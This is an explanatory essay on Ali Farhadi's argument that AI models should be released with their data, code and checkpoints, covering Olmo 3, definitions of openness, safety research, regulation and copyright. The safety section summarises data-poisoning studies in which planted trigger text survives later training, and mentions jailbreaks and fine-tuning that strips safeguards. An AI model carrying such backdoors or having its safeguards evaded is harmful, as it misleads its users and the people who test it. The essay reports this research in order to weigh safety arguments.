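# Ali Farhadi's case for fully open AI models

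## Who Ali Farhadi is and what he means by "open"

Ali Farhadi is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who ran the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research laboratory in Seattle, from July 2023 to March 2026. In that job he argued that a developer who calls an AI model open should publish everything that went into it: the data, code, test results and documentation, as well as the finished model. Most well-known models called open come without their data. Farhadi thought the missing parts mattered for safety, regulation, science and competition between companies.

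Farhadi's field is computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. He has been a professor since 2012, according to MIT Technology Review's *Ali Farhadi*, and in 2015 he joined Ai2 to start its computer vision team. While there he co-founded Xnor.ai, whose models ran on small devices instead of in data centres. Apple bought it in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, GeekWire reported, and Farhadi led machine learning work at Apple until Ai2 hired him back as chief executive. When his appointment was announced, he was already calling for research in which "data, algorithms, and models are open and available to all" (AI2, 2023). He has since moved to Microsoft's Superintelligence team, while keeping his university post, to work on models at a scale that a nonprofit struggles to pay for, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*.

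Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 in 2014. It had about 200 staff when Farhadi left, according to GeekWire, and in 2022 Allen's estate supplied more than 95% of its $100 million in annual funding. When the journalist Ken Yeung, of the newsletter The AI Economy, asked Farhadi in late 2024 what set Ai2 apart from the big AI companies, Farhadi first mentioned that it has no shareholders. Without shareholders, Ai2 could give away work that a company would have to sell.

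### What goes into a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are often billions of numbers. These numbers are close to random when training starts. The training code feeds in the training data, cut into words and fragments of words called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the code adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct one more likely. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned, but a person who opens the weights file sees only numbers.

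Developers save copies of a model's weights during training, called checkpoints. Ai2's first fully open language model, which *OLMo* (2024) describes, came with more than 500 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 training steps. Ai2 also released tools for looking up which text the model was trained on at each step. Researchers can use the checkpoints and these tools to find out roughly when the model learned something and what text it was training on at the time.

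Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts. Fine-tuning requires the weights but not the original training data, so the weights alone are useful to many people.

### Farhadi's definition and his test

In a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum on AI, Farhadi described open and closed as a spectrum. A model sits further towards the open end the more outsiders can get at its components, inspect and modify it, and see how its developer built it. He kept the word "open" for the far end, for a model "released in full", and listed what that includes: training data, weights, training configurations, evaluations and documentation. (The list leaves out training code. Ai2 publishes its code, so "in full" presumably covers it.)

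Farhadi used "closed" more broadly than most people do, to mean any model that comes without information "key to understanding how the models were made". Read literally, that includes many models that anyone can download, because their makers disclose little about the data. Lambert (2026), a researcher who helped build OLMo, follows the more common usage in his Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*. He separates three groups: models that outsiders can reach only through the owner's service, open-weight models, and open source models, which also come with data and code. Ai2 calls the last group fully open.

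In interviews, Farhadi preferred to define openness with a test rather than a list. He told Yeung that openness means he can "understand your work to the extent that I could change it". Sometimes he needs to make changes early in the pipeline, sometimes he needs to branch off partway, and sometimes he only wants the end product and the right to use it. He told the Associated Press that open source means access to "every part of the puzzle". The test explains the list, since nobody can alter the early stages of training without the data and settings for those stages. But the test is vaguer than the list, because whether someone "could" change a model depends partly on what they can afford.

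A closed model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT meets none of these criteria. It runs on the owner's computers, and users send it text and get text back under the owner's terms.

Open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and China's DeepSeek do much better. As Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains, people can run such a model on their own hardware and fine-tune it on data they never have to share. What they may do with it depends partly on the licence. Lambert notes that DeepSeek uses a permissive one, while Meta attaches a use policy to Llama. But users have no access to the early pipeline of either model. If a user suspects that a model's odd answers about a drug come from bad web pages in its training data, the user can try to correct the answers with further training, but cannot find the pages, remove them and train the model again.

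Farhadi called open weights "great" but would not call them open source. How much it matters what open weights leave out depends on the user. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Weights alone are evidently enough for many people. But Farhadi had scientists in mind. He told the Associated Press that they can do only so much by downloading a model built from web text and fine-tuning it, and that he wanted them to be able to train their own.

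Nvidia's Nemotron models are harder to classify. Lambert gives them as the prime example of the spectrum because Nvidia releases a good amount of the data behind them, but not all of it. Outsiders can study the published data, change it and train on it, but they will get a somewhat different model. When Nemotron does something strange, nobody outside Nvidia can rule out the unpublished data as the cause. Nemotron is not open by Farhadi's definition, but it passes his test for many practical purposes, so a spectrum seems more helpful here than a yes or no.

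### What Olmo 3 includes

The fourth case is Ai2's own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which Farhadi co-authored, presents a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It argues that developers should release the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and piece of software behind the final product. Ai2's accompanying announcement, also titled *Olmo 3*, gives the reason in terms close to Farhadi's test. Many useful changes involve adding specialist knowledge deep in the pipeline, which people can't do with only the finished model.

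Three stages of training produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then turns it into three variants. For each base stage, Ai2 released both the "mix", the tokens it used, and the larger "pool" it drew them from.

| Stage | Purpose | Data in the release | Models in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General learning from up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Dolma 3 Mix (about 6 trillion tokens), a 9-trillion-token pool and a 150-billion-token sample | All intermediate checkpoints and the model at the end of the stage |
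| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens aimed at code, maths and general knowledge | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix, a 2-trillion-token pool and a 10-billion-token sample | The same |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion further tokens, so that the model can handle long documents | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix and a 640-billion-token pool | The same, ending in Olmo 3 Base |
| Post-training: Think | Step-by-step reasoning before an answer | Dolci Think: worked examples, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems for reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Olmo 3 Think, 7B and 32B |
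| Post-training: Instruct | Short, direct answers and use of software tools | Dolci Instruct, with the same three parts | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B and Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B |
| Post-training: RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning straight from the base model, for research | Dolci RL-Zero | 7B versions for maths, code, instruction following and a general mix |

The release also includes the code for both stages of training, the programs that cleaned the data and removed duplicates, the evaluation suite, a tool for finding test questions that have leaked into training data, and the training logs.

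Olmo 3 passes Farhadi's test at every stage, at least in principle, and the remaining obstacle is money. Ettinger and colleagues put the main 32-billion-weight training run at about 56 days on 1,024 high-end Nvidia chips, or $2.75 million at rental prices. Few university groups could afford to repeat that to see what happens when they change the first stage. They can instead start from a late checkpoint or train a small model on the sample data, which Ai2 published for that purpose.

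Another fair objection is that Ai2 wrote both the test and the model that passes it. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic database, provides an outside check. It scores models on criteria including data, weights, code, documentation and licences. In its August 2026 listing, the larger Olmo 3 base model ranks fourth, behind YuLan-Mini, Apertus and BLOOM and far above DeepSeek and the Llama models.

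### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, an open source AI system must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. To make this possible, the OSI requires the weights, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, and what it calls "Data Information".

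The definition requires a description of the data, called Data Information, but not the data itself, as BigDATAwire (2024) pointed out when the definition came out. The description has to be good enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where to get any data that is public or for sale. The definition mentions checkpoints only as an example of what a developer might include.

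OSI's FAQ is not quite consistent with its definition on this point. *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* states that data anyone may legally copy and reshare "must be shared", but requires only a description of data that is just viewable online, purchasable or private. The definition contains no such rule. A developer who thoroughly documented a freely licensed dataset but kept it private would seem to meet the definition but not the FAQ's requirement.

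OSI had reasons for not requiring developers to release all their training data. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to publish them. Laws that permit training on a text often forbid sharing it. Volunteers who examined real systems for OSI also concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than the data did. OSI argues that a definition requiring all the data would reduce open source AI to a tiny niche.

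Farhadi's definition makes no exception for the hospital, whose model could qualify as open source under OSI's rules but would not be "released in full" under his. OSI's argument is strong for medical records but weaker for ordinary web text. Ai2, a nonprofit, has published trillions of tokens of such text, though that does not prove every developer could lawfully do the same. A description of the data is also less useful than the data itself, because someone who rebuilds a dataset from it gets a similar model but cannot use that model to trace a particular answer from the original back to a particular document. OSI is stricter than Farhadi on licences, since his 2023 statement mentions an Ai2 licence with restrictions on use.

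Most actual models either meet both standards or fail both. When OSI's volunteers tried out the definition, OLMo, Pythia, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. OSI calls these results a learning exercise and does not certify models. The definition may still change. In November 2026 OSI announced *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of meetings about the definition's future.

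The prominent developers don't meet even the looser standard. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the data recipe that OSI requires. The finding covers only notable releases, and Mozilla opens the same report by praising a Swiss consortium that published weights, data and training code. Mozilla also muddles the standard a little by printing the finding beside ten criteria from OSI's older definition for software, none of which covers training data.

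### Private data and "open washing"

When the Associated Press asked Farhadi why developers withhold their data, he offered two guesses. One was that some of the data contains "questionable material". The other was that the data is the real intellectual property, which companies spend heavily to collect and refine because better data makes a better model. He thought they were right to value it so highly. If data matters that much, a release without it leaves out the most informative part, but Farhadi was also asking companies to give competitors their most valuable asset. He didn't mention OSI's more innocent explanation, that a developer may lack the right to republish the data.

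He was less forgiving of people who called partial releases open source, though he did not much care what else they called them. He used the phrase "open wash" with Yeung to mean keeping a model closed in substance while claiming to lead in open source. The European Open Source AI Index likewise accuses Meta of aggressively marketing Llama as "open source" when little besides the weights is open.

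The label can mislead even when no one exaggerates, because a developer can put a genuine open source licence on a file of weights and publish nothing about the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence, but adds that this does not mean they meet OSI's definition of open source AI.

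Ai2's own Tülu 3 is a borderline case. It is a published recipe, with data and code, for turning a base model into an assistant, and Lambert lists it among the fully open releases. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the largest version, Tülu 3 405B, starts from Meta's Llama 3.1. Anyone can change the training Ai2 added, but only Meta can change the training that came before it, so by Farhadi's own test the recipe is open but the finished model is not.

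## The argument that openness makes AI safer

Farhadi thought powerful AI models were safer open, while many people who want companies to keep them closed say the opposite. In October 2023 he told Steve Lohr of the New York Times that he was "pushing for a glass box", a remark Ai2 (2023) repeated in its newsletter. If developers open up the whole model, he said, people can talk about its behaviour and partly explain what happens inside.

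The argument has four parts, which come from different talks and interviews:

1. Testing a model is not scientific unless outsiders know what it trained on. "Without actual openness, it's hard to be scientific about the evaluation," he said at a conference in New York, according to Axios' *Allen Institute CEO*.
2. Developers should correct bad behaviour at its source, in the data and the weights, instead of patching it afterwards. Farhadi gave an example in an October 2023 keynote, and Madrona's *IA Summit 2023 Ali Farhadi* (2023) has the transcript.
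3. Many experts will fix a problem faster than a few. He asked the New York audience to choose between a world where only a handful of people can fix a threat and one with "millions of experts who can jump on the call and solve the problem".
4. Secrecy does not make a model safe. "Closed and safe are not synonyms," Farhadi told the Senate forum.

The last claim is the easiest to accept, but it does little to show that openness makes models safer, since open and closed models can both be dangerous. Farhadi needs the other three claims to show that.

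### Leaked test answers

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are on the web, where most training data comes from, so a model may have been trained on the answers. Its score then partly measures memory. Safety tests could have the same problem. A model trained on a test's harmful requests might refuse those but still help with similar ones.

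Farhadi told The AI Economy that the field was in an "evaluation crisis". By his account, Ai2 built half the benchmarks in the tables that companies publish. One model's score on an Ai2 benchmark shocked him because he knew how hard the questions were. He later learned that the developer had given the model part of the answer, on purpose or by mistake. He didn't name the model, so outsiders can't check the story. He admitted that nobody had a solution to the crisis.

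Open data lets testers search for leaked test questions, although a simple search finds only exact copies. Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that reworded copies can also inflate apparent progress, according to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026). This supports Farhadi's case, because outsiders could hardly have looked for reworded copies in data they didn't have. It also means that even with published data, testers need more than a simple search to find leaks.

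Testers can also avoid leaks by writing new questions and keeping them private, which works on closed models too, so Farhadi's claim is too strong as he put it. But with private tests the public has to trust the tester, and the results don't show why an earlier score was so high.

### Task vectors

In the keynote, Farhadi described a developer who discovers that its model produces toxic text. He said the developer can put a "bandage" on the model and scold it each time, but someone will then jailbreak it by finding a prompt that gets around the restriction. Ai2's *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* (2024) makes the same criticism of fixes built on top of closed models, saying that these fixes tend to patch one narrow behaviour at a time. Farhadi preferred to make the model unlearn the toxic behaviour.

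His method came from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, a paper he co-authored. It starts with a model's weights, θ_pre, and fine-tunes a copy on toxic text, which gives new weights, θ_toxic. The difference between them is the "task vector":

τ = θ_toxic − θ_pre

The vector records how far each weight moved, and in which direction, as the model became more toxic. The researchers then move the original model the opposite way:

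θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the vector to subtract from the original weights. If one weight was 0.50 before the toxic training and 0.56 after it, its entry in the vector is 0.06. With λ at 0.5, the new weight is 0.47. Subtracting too much damages the model's ordinary writing, so the researchers used the largest λ that kept its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts normal text, within half a point of the original.

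They tried this on three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using online comments with high toxicity ratings. A classifier then counted the toxic texts among 1,000 that each model generated. The share fell from 4.8% to 0.8% for the large version, from 4.3% to 1.8% for the medium one and from 3.7% to 2.5% for the small one. Subtracting a random vector of the same size from the large model made no difference, so the reduction depended on the vector's direction. Fine-tuning the large model on harmless comments reduced the share less, to 1.8%.

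Farhadi told his audience that the edited model was as accurate as the original and "10x less toxic". The best of these results is a sixfold drop, with slightly worse perplexity. That is still good, but a more serious problem is that the simple method doesn't carry over well to newer models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) tested the method on Meta's Llama-2-7B and found that it couldn't cut toxicity effectively without harming other abilities. The vector for toxicity overlapped with the vectors for unrelated skills. A refined version that first removes the overlap worked.

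None of this required the models' original training data. Ilharco and colleagues used GPT-2's weights and some toxic comments. So Farhadi's most vivid example supports releasing weights, which he considered insufficient. It is also debatable whether editing a finished model counts as fixing the problem at its source. Later in the same talk, he said that developers will struggle to stop a model from revealing information it has encoded, even with such techniques, and would do better to keep that information out of the training data.

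Retraining a model takes nearly the whole release, plus the money for another training run. To check whether test answers leaked into the training data, outsiders need only the data or a way to search it, not the weights. A company that feared misuse could offer such a search and keep its weights private. Farhadi wouldn't call that model open, but the company would have answered much of his complaint about testing. The millions of experts can do a good deal with weights alone, though they often need the data as well to find the cause of a fault.

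### Safety research on Ai2's models

The best evidence for full openness is research that outsiders could not have done with weights alone, such as studies of data poisoning. In a poisoning attack, someone plants text in the training data so that the model later misbehaves, often only when a secret trigger phrase appears. To study this, researchers have to control a model's training from the beginning.

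For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a team used OLMo's code to train models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, Ai2's open text collection. The team then trained the models further to be helpful and safe. According to the summary in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats part of the work, the team poisoned 0.1% of the data for each kind of attack, and the effects often survived the later training. A denial-of-service attack, which makes the model useless when a trigger appears, survived even at 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

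The repeat used a newer Ai2 model with a billion weights and fitted many experiments into a single training run, so it also partly answers the objection that nobody can afford such research. Without the trigger, the poisoned model behaved much like the clean one, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. Someone with the training data could at least look for it.

Checkpoints allow a different kind of study. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, took twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 and sent them harmful requests from two public test sets, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Another AI model judged whether each final answer gave real help. These were the shares of unsafe answers:

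| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after training on example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after training on example answers | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Post-training made both versions much safer than the base model, but the Instruct model was safest after the first stage. Its share of unsafe responses on AILuminate then doubled. The next stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, made both versions less safe. Someone with only the final weights would have seen a fairly safe model without knowing that Ai2 had trained a safer one earlier.

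Think, the version that reasons step by step, was less safe than Instruct throughout. The study can't show whether reasoning caused this, because the two versions were also trained on different data. Since Ai2 published both sets of data, another team could test whether reasoning was the cause.

Ai2's own tool OLMoTrace goes further back, from an answer to the training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, a paper that Farhadi co-authored, explain how it searches the 4.6 trillion tokens behind one of the OLMo 2 models. Ai2 sorts every position in that text alphabetically by the words that follow it, so that a computer can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. The tool then works in several steps:

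1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the rarest of them. To estimate rarity, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's test, yields 23 stretches.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, merges any overlaps and ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation.

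The tool took 4.46 seconds on average to find the matches and fetch the documents. In one example, OLMo solved a competition maths problem, and the tool found one of the model's calculation steps word for word in the post-training data.

A match is not proof of a cause, as Liu and colleagues warn. The model might have given the same answer without that document. Nor does the tool always match the part of an answer that matters most. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports its use on moral judgments by OLMo-2-32B. Little of the text matched the training data at all. Of the words that did, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decision. (The decision is presumably also the shortest part, which would explain some of that.)

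The tool also fails when text is paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on computer code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

Outsiders can't do even this much with most other models. A closed developer could run the same search privately, because the method works for anyone who has the full training data. So whether safety requires publication depends partly on how much people trust developers to look for problems and report what they find.

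### Fixes that nobody has to install

Outsiders sometimes repair other people's models. Latif and colleagues reduced the unsafe output of VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model, using only 30 training prompts, and the model kept most of its ability in maths. They needed the weights but not the original data. Farhadi had this kind of help in mind when he spoke of millions of experts.

But publishing a repaired model doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded. When a closed model has a fault, its owner can fix it for every user. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that released weights "cannot be contained", and others can fine-tune them to get around the safeguards. Old versions of open source software also stay in use, but people running a faulty program usually want the patch, whereas someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a safer one.

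The toxicity experiment shows how easily people can use the same access to make a model more harmful. Before the researchers subtracted their vector, they had to train a toxic copy of GPT-2, and 57% of what the large version then wrote was toxic. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it, according to earlier work that Latif and colleagues cite.

Farhadi's remark about experts deals with finding a fix but not with getting people to use it. Finding a fix may be enough for faults that hurt the user, such as bad medical advice, but the argument is much less convincing for deliberate misuse.

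Outside experts' findings may also not apply to the strongest models, which may behave differently from the ones they studied. Most of the research above used models with 7 billion weights or fewer. Latif and colleagues found a hint of such a difference in Qwen3, an open-weight family from Alibaba whose users can switch step-by-step reasoning on or off. Switching it on raised the unsafe share by 5.7 percentage points in the smallest model and 9.1 in the next, but by only 2.5 and 1.7 in the two larger ones. The larger two ran in compressed form, which may account for some of the difference. A researcher who tested only the small models would have overestimated the effect in the larger ones, and even the largest of the four had just 8 billion weights.

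### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models usually reply that critics should look at marginal risk, the additional harm that a release makes possible. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed model or an ordinary web search, keeping one more model private achieves little.

Researchers from Princeton and Stanford held a workshop on the question in 2023 and then reviewed the evidence. They wrote for Princeton Engineering (2024) that they had found very little to suggest that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did. Tech Brew (2024) gave fake intimate images and election interference as examples of misuse in its coverage of a *Science* paper by Stanford researchers on the same subject.

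This was a good reply in 2024, but it has weakened as open models have improved. We can infer little about much stronger models from a lack of evidence about the models of that time. According to the European think tank CFG, the UK-led International AI Safety Report has warned that future open-weight releases will probably help even moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments.

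Marginal risk can also mislead when releases come quickly. CFG describes how DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models within weeks of another developer's release, with similar ability but no comparable safety evaluations. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little risk because a similar one was already out, even as the models anyone can download keep getting stronger.

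The reply better supports Farhadi's call to release training data and code, which set him apart from other advocates of openness. Once a model's weights are public, someone who wants to misuse it gains little from also having the data and code. An attacker could still use a published list of sources to choose where to plant poisoned text, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could expose private or toxic material in the data. But these risks seem small beside those of releasing a very capable model's weights. A person could reasonably want Meta to publish Llama's training data but want the strongest models to stay closed.

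*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers release models in tiers, and open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. In 2024, Farhadi's Ai2 had a safety committee and a research review board, but its models were well behind the strongest ones, so it didn't have to decide whether to open the most capable models.

### Farhadi's view of the danger

Farhadi used the words "hypothetical threat" when he asked his New York audience which world they would prefer. He was setting up a scenario, so the phrase isn't clear evidence that he dismissed the danger. He told The AI Economy more bluntly that companies had first claimed only they could afford to build large language models, and then, when others built them too, claimed the models were so dangerous that only a select few could handle them. He blamed a "hype-making machine" run by for-profit companies.

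Farhadi worried that the industry was deploying AI on a massive scale with a shallow understanding of it. He thought closing the technology off would be the most dangerous course for AI and for humanity.

Farhadi was right that companies can profit from calling their products too dangerous to share, which is a reason to check their claims. But a profit motive doesn't make the claims false, and organisations with no model to sell have raised similar concerns. Some people who worry about far more powerful AI favour releasing weights openly for now, because that makes safety research easier. So Farhadi could have accepted much of the concern about danger and still kept a good part of his case.

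Farhadi has consistently dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that can match people at most mental work. In 2024 he called it "marketing jargon" and joked that any student of his who used the term would graduate six months late. In August 2026, when he was head of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, GeekWire asked him about AGI and he answered, "I don't understand what that means."

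The term is vague, but the case for caution doesn't depend on it. A model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers is dangerous whatever else it can do. Models have improved a great deal since Farhadi spoke of a hypothetical threat. They now carry out long tasks as agents, so a criminal can use them to do some of the work as well as to get advice. Farhadi's own team has built a model for cybersecurity, a field in which the skills of defenders and attackers overlap. Microsoft has not released its frontier models openly. Farhadi told GeekWire that he was still "a big advocate of open source" and didn't rule out an open release, though none seemed to be planned soon.

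## His views on regulation and copyright

Farhadi set out his policy views most fully at a US Senate forum on 29 November 2023. It was the seventh in a series of closed-door meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held to help senators understand AI. In his *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), Schumer gave the group three hours to discuss transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright, which he thought were too intertwined to separate. Farhadi presumably faced some sceptics on copyright, since the other speakers came from organisations such as Sony Music, the Motion Picture Association and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Axios' *Next Senate AI forum will focus on IP and copyright* (2023). Farhadi spoke for Ai2, so his statement gives the institute's positions as well as his own.

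### What he asked the Senate for

Farhadi told the senators that it was "premature" to regulate explainability, the ability to say why a model gives a particular answer, because researchers don't yet know why AI systems make certain decisions. Suppose a law required banks to give the true reason whenever an AI model turned down a loan. A bank that used a large neural network could give a plausible reason but might have no way to check it. Farhadi offered Ai2's help in identifying open research questions, so that Congress would not pass "unachievable mandates".

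He wanted public money for computing, data and "most importantly evaluation". One channel was the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing power and data. Ai2 had promised Dolma to its pilot. He also wanted incentives for developers to work openly, including "reasonable protections" from legal risk. Finally, he asked the government to promote AI literacy, so that people understand a technology they increasingly use and the country trains its next researchers.

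None of these requests would restrict what a developer may release or sell. The emphasis on evaluation fits his complaint that the field's tests are unreliable. Literacy is the vaguest item, since he called it overdue but proposed no programme.

### Safety as a technical problem

A year later Farhadi made a more general argument about regulation to The AI Economy. He began by complaining that debates about safety, bias and ethics were holding back the adoption of AI. He said people have these debates because nobody understands the models well enough. Developers lack "parametric control" over the output, by which he seems to have meant being able to change a model's behaviour predictably by changing its weights.

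Farhadi argues that telling people not to misuse a model in certain ways "is not going to make it any safer". He says researchers first have to learn what a model has encoded, how to put things in or get them out, and how to correct mistakes at scale. Once those methods exist, "it becomes the job of a policy maker".

Farhadi said "there should be regulations" and expected policy to adjust as people learned more. But he thought having the wrong policy would be "way worse than not having a policy".

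He was right that Congress can't produce a research result by passing a law. But governments often regulate products that scientists don't fully understand. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, though researchers still argue about how it works. Regulators could approve it because trials showed what it did to patients. A law on AI could likewise require developers to test a model, report accidents or delay a release, without requiring anyone to explain how the model works.

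Farhadi could answer that drug trials are much better than AI tests. If the field has an evaluation crisis, a law that requires developers to pass today's tests might certify dangerous models as safe, and laws are slow to change. That is a good reason to write such a law carefully, but it doesn't show that a flawed law would be worse than none, and he gave no example of one that was. Waiting for the science is also risky, since companies were already deploying the models he worried about.

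Legislators can also prepare before they write any rules. In *Statement of Zachary Graves*, Graves told the same Senate forum that Congress should engage early with AI governance, and described his work to build its technical expertise.

Farhadi's argument is weakest against disclosure rules. A developer doesn't need to understand a model to list what went into it, and such rules could require some of the openness he wanted. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) said that protecting creators might include transparency about the data in AI systems. Farhadi asked the Senate for incentives and did not discuss a disclosure requirement. A summary would fall far short of his definition of open, but outsiders would learn more from it than most developers disclose now.

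California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for the most expensive AI models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, which 228 people signed, argued that the bill would stifle open-source development. Farhadi did not sign the letter, and he seems to have taken no public position on the bill.

### Training on copyrighted work

Farhadi told the senators that training on copyrighted works is "at minimum, fair use". Fair use is the part of US copyright law that allows some copying of protected work without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

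He gave two reasons. He said training data is valuable for its volume and diversity, not for its creative expression. He also said nobody would read a training dataset as a substitute for the original works after the filtering and processing.

The first reason is shaky, because developers care about quality as well as volume. According to VentureBeat's *AI2's open source OLMo model gets a more diversified dataset, two-stage curriculum*, Ai2 trained an updated OLMo in two stages and chose a "high-quality subset" of its data for the second, including all its Wikipedia text. Quality isn't the same as creativity, but good writing often has both. The second reason holds for the dataset but may not hold for the finished model, since a reader might ask it for a story in a novelist's style instead of buying the novel.

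Farhadi also wanted courts to judge infringement only by what an AI system produces. On that view, a company could copy a million novels for training and be liable only if its model reproduced protected passages. He acknowledged that training might lead to such output, and argued that open models let researchers study the link between the two. Ai2 later released OLMoTrace, which lets people do some of this.

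His best point was that copyright law gives developers a reason not to publish their training data. A novelist can search Dolma for her own book, but she can't search the data behind a closed model. If both developers copied the book, the one that published its data is easier to sue. Farhadi complained that the law offers no "safe harbor or negligence standards". A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions, as US law does for websites that remove infringing uploads when the owner complains. Under a negligence standard, a developer would be liable only if it was careless, whereas people can now infringe copyright without knowing it.

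A company that keeps its training data secret can still be sued, as Anthropic and Meta were, and a court can order it to hand over records. But a copyright owner needs some grounds to sue, and published data supplies them.

Farhadi did not say what a developer should have to do to qualify for the protection. One possible condition is that the developer publish its data and delete works when their owners object. But deleting a book from a dataset doesn't delete what a model has already learned from it, so owners would give up a claim in exchange for an incomplete remedy.

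### What the courts have decided

*Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reported on 5 November that US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work. Two federal judges in California addressed the question in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence that its model harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

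Both judges ruled on the evidence before them (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, 2026), so neither ruling covers AI training in general. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the remaining claims in *Bartz*, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026 (Mills, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, 2026).

The first appeals court to rule sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that it adds to court opinions. The case concerned 2,243 headnotes. A trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defence in February 2025, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The Third Circuit upheld that result on 29 September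 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, argues that the court cared mainly about Ross's purpose for the model, which was to compete with Westlaw.

This case is awkward for Farhadi's position. Ross's tool answered questions with court opinions and did not show users the headnotes. Ross would probably have won under a test based only on outputs.

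Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. According to Law360, the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (*3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*) and stressed that it was not about generative AI (*3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan (2026) argues that the reasoning threatens makers of generative AI anyway (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Mills goes further and reads the decision as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. Mills's reading seems too broad, given how the judges described the case.

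So "at minimum, fair use" goes further than the courts have. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office said that some training might qualify as fair use and some might not, according to EconoTimes. Alsup's distinction could help an open developer a little, because a developer that publishes its data with clear sources can show that it didn't rely on pirated copies.

### From ImpACT to permissive licences

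In his Senate statement, Farhadi said that Ai2 released models and data, when possible, under "a responsible AI license" called ImpACT. Ai2 had introduced it in August 2023 as something developers could do while regulation took its time. Ai2 sorted each dataset or model by risk, and the terms depended on the level, as the institute's page on the AI2 ImpACT Licenses sets out:

| Risk level | Use it and build on it | Share the original | Share what you build |
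|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medium | Yes | No | Yes |
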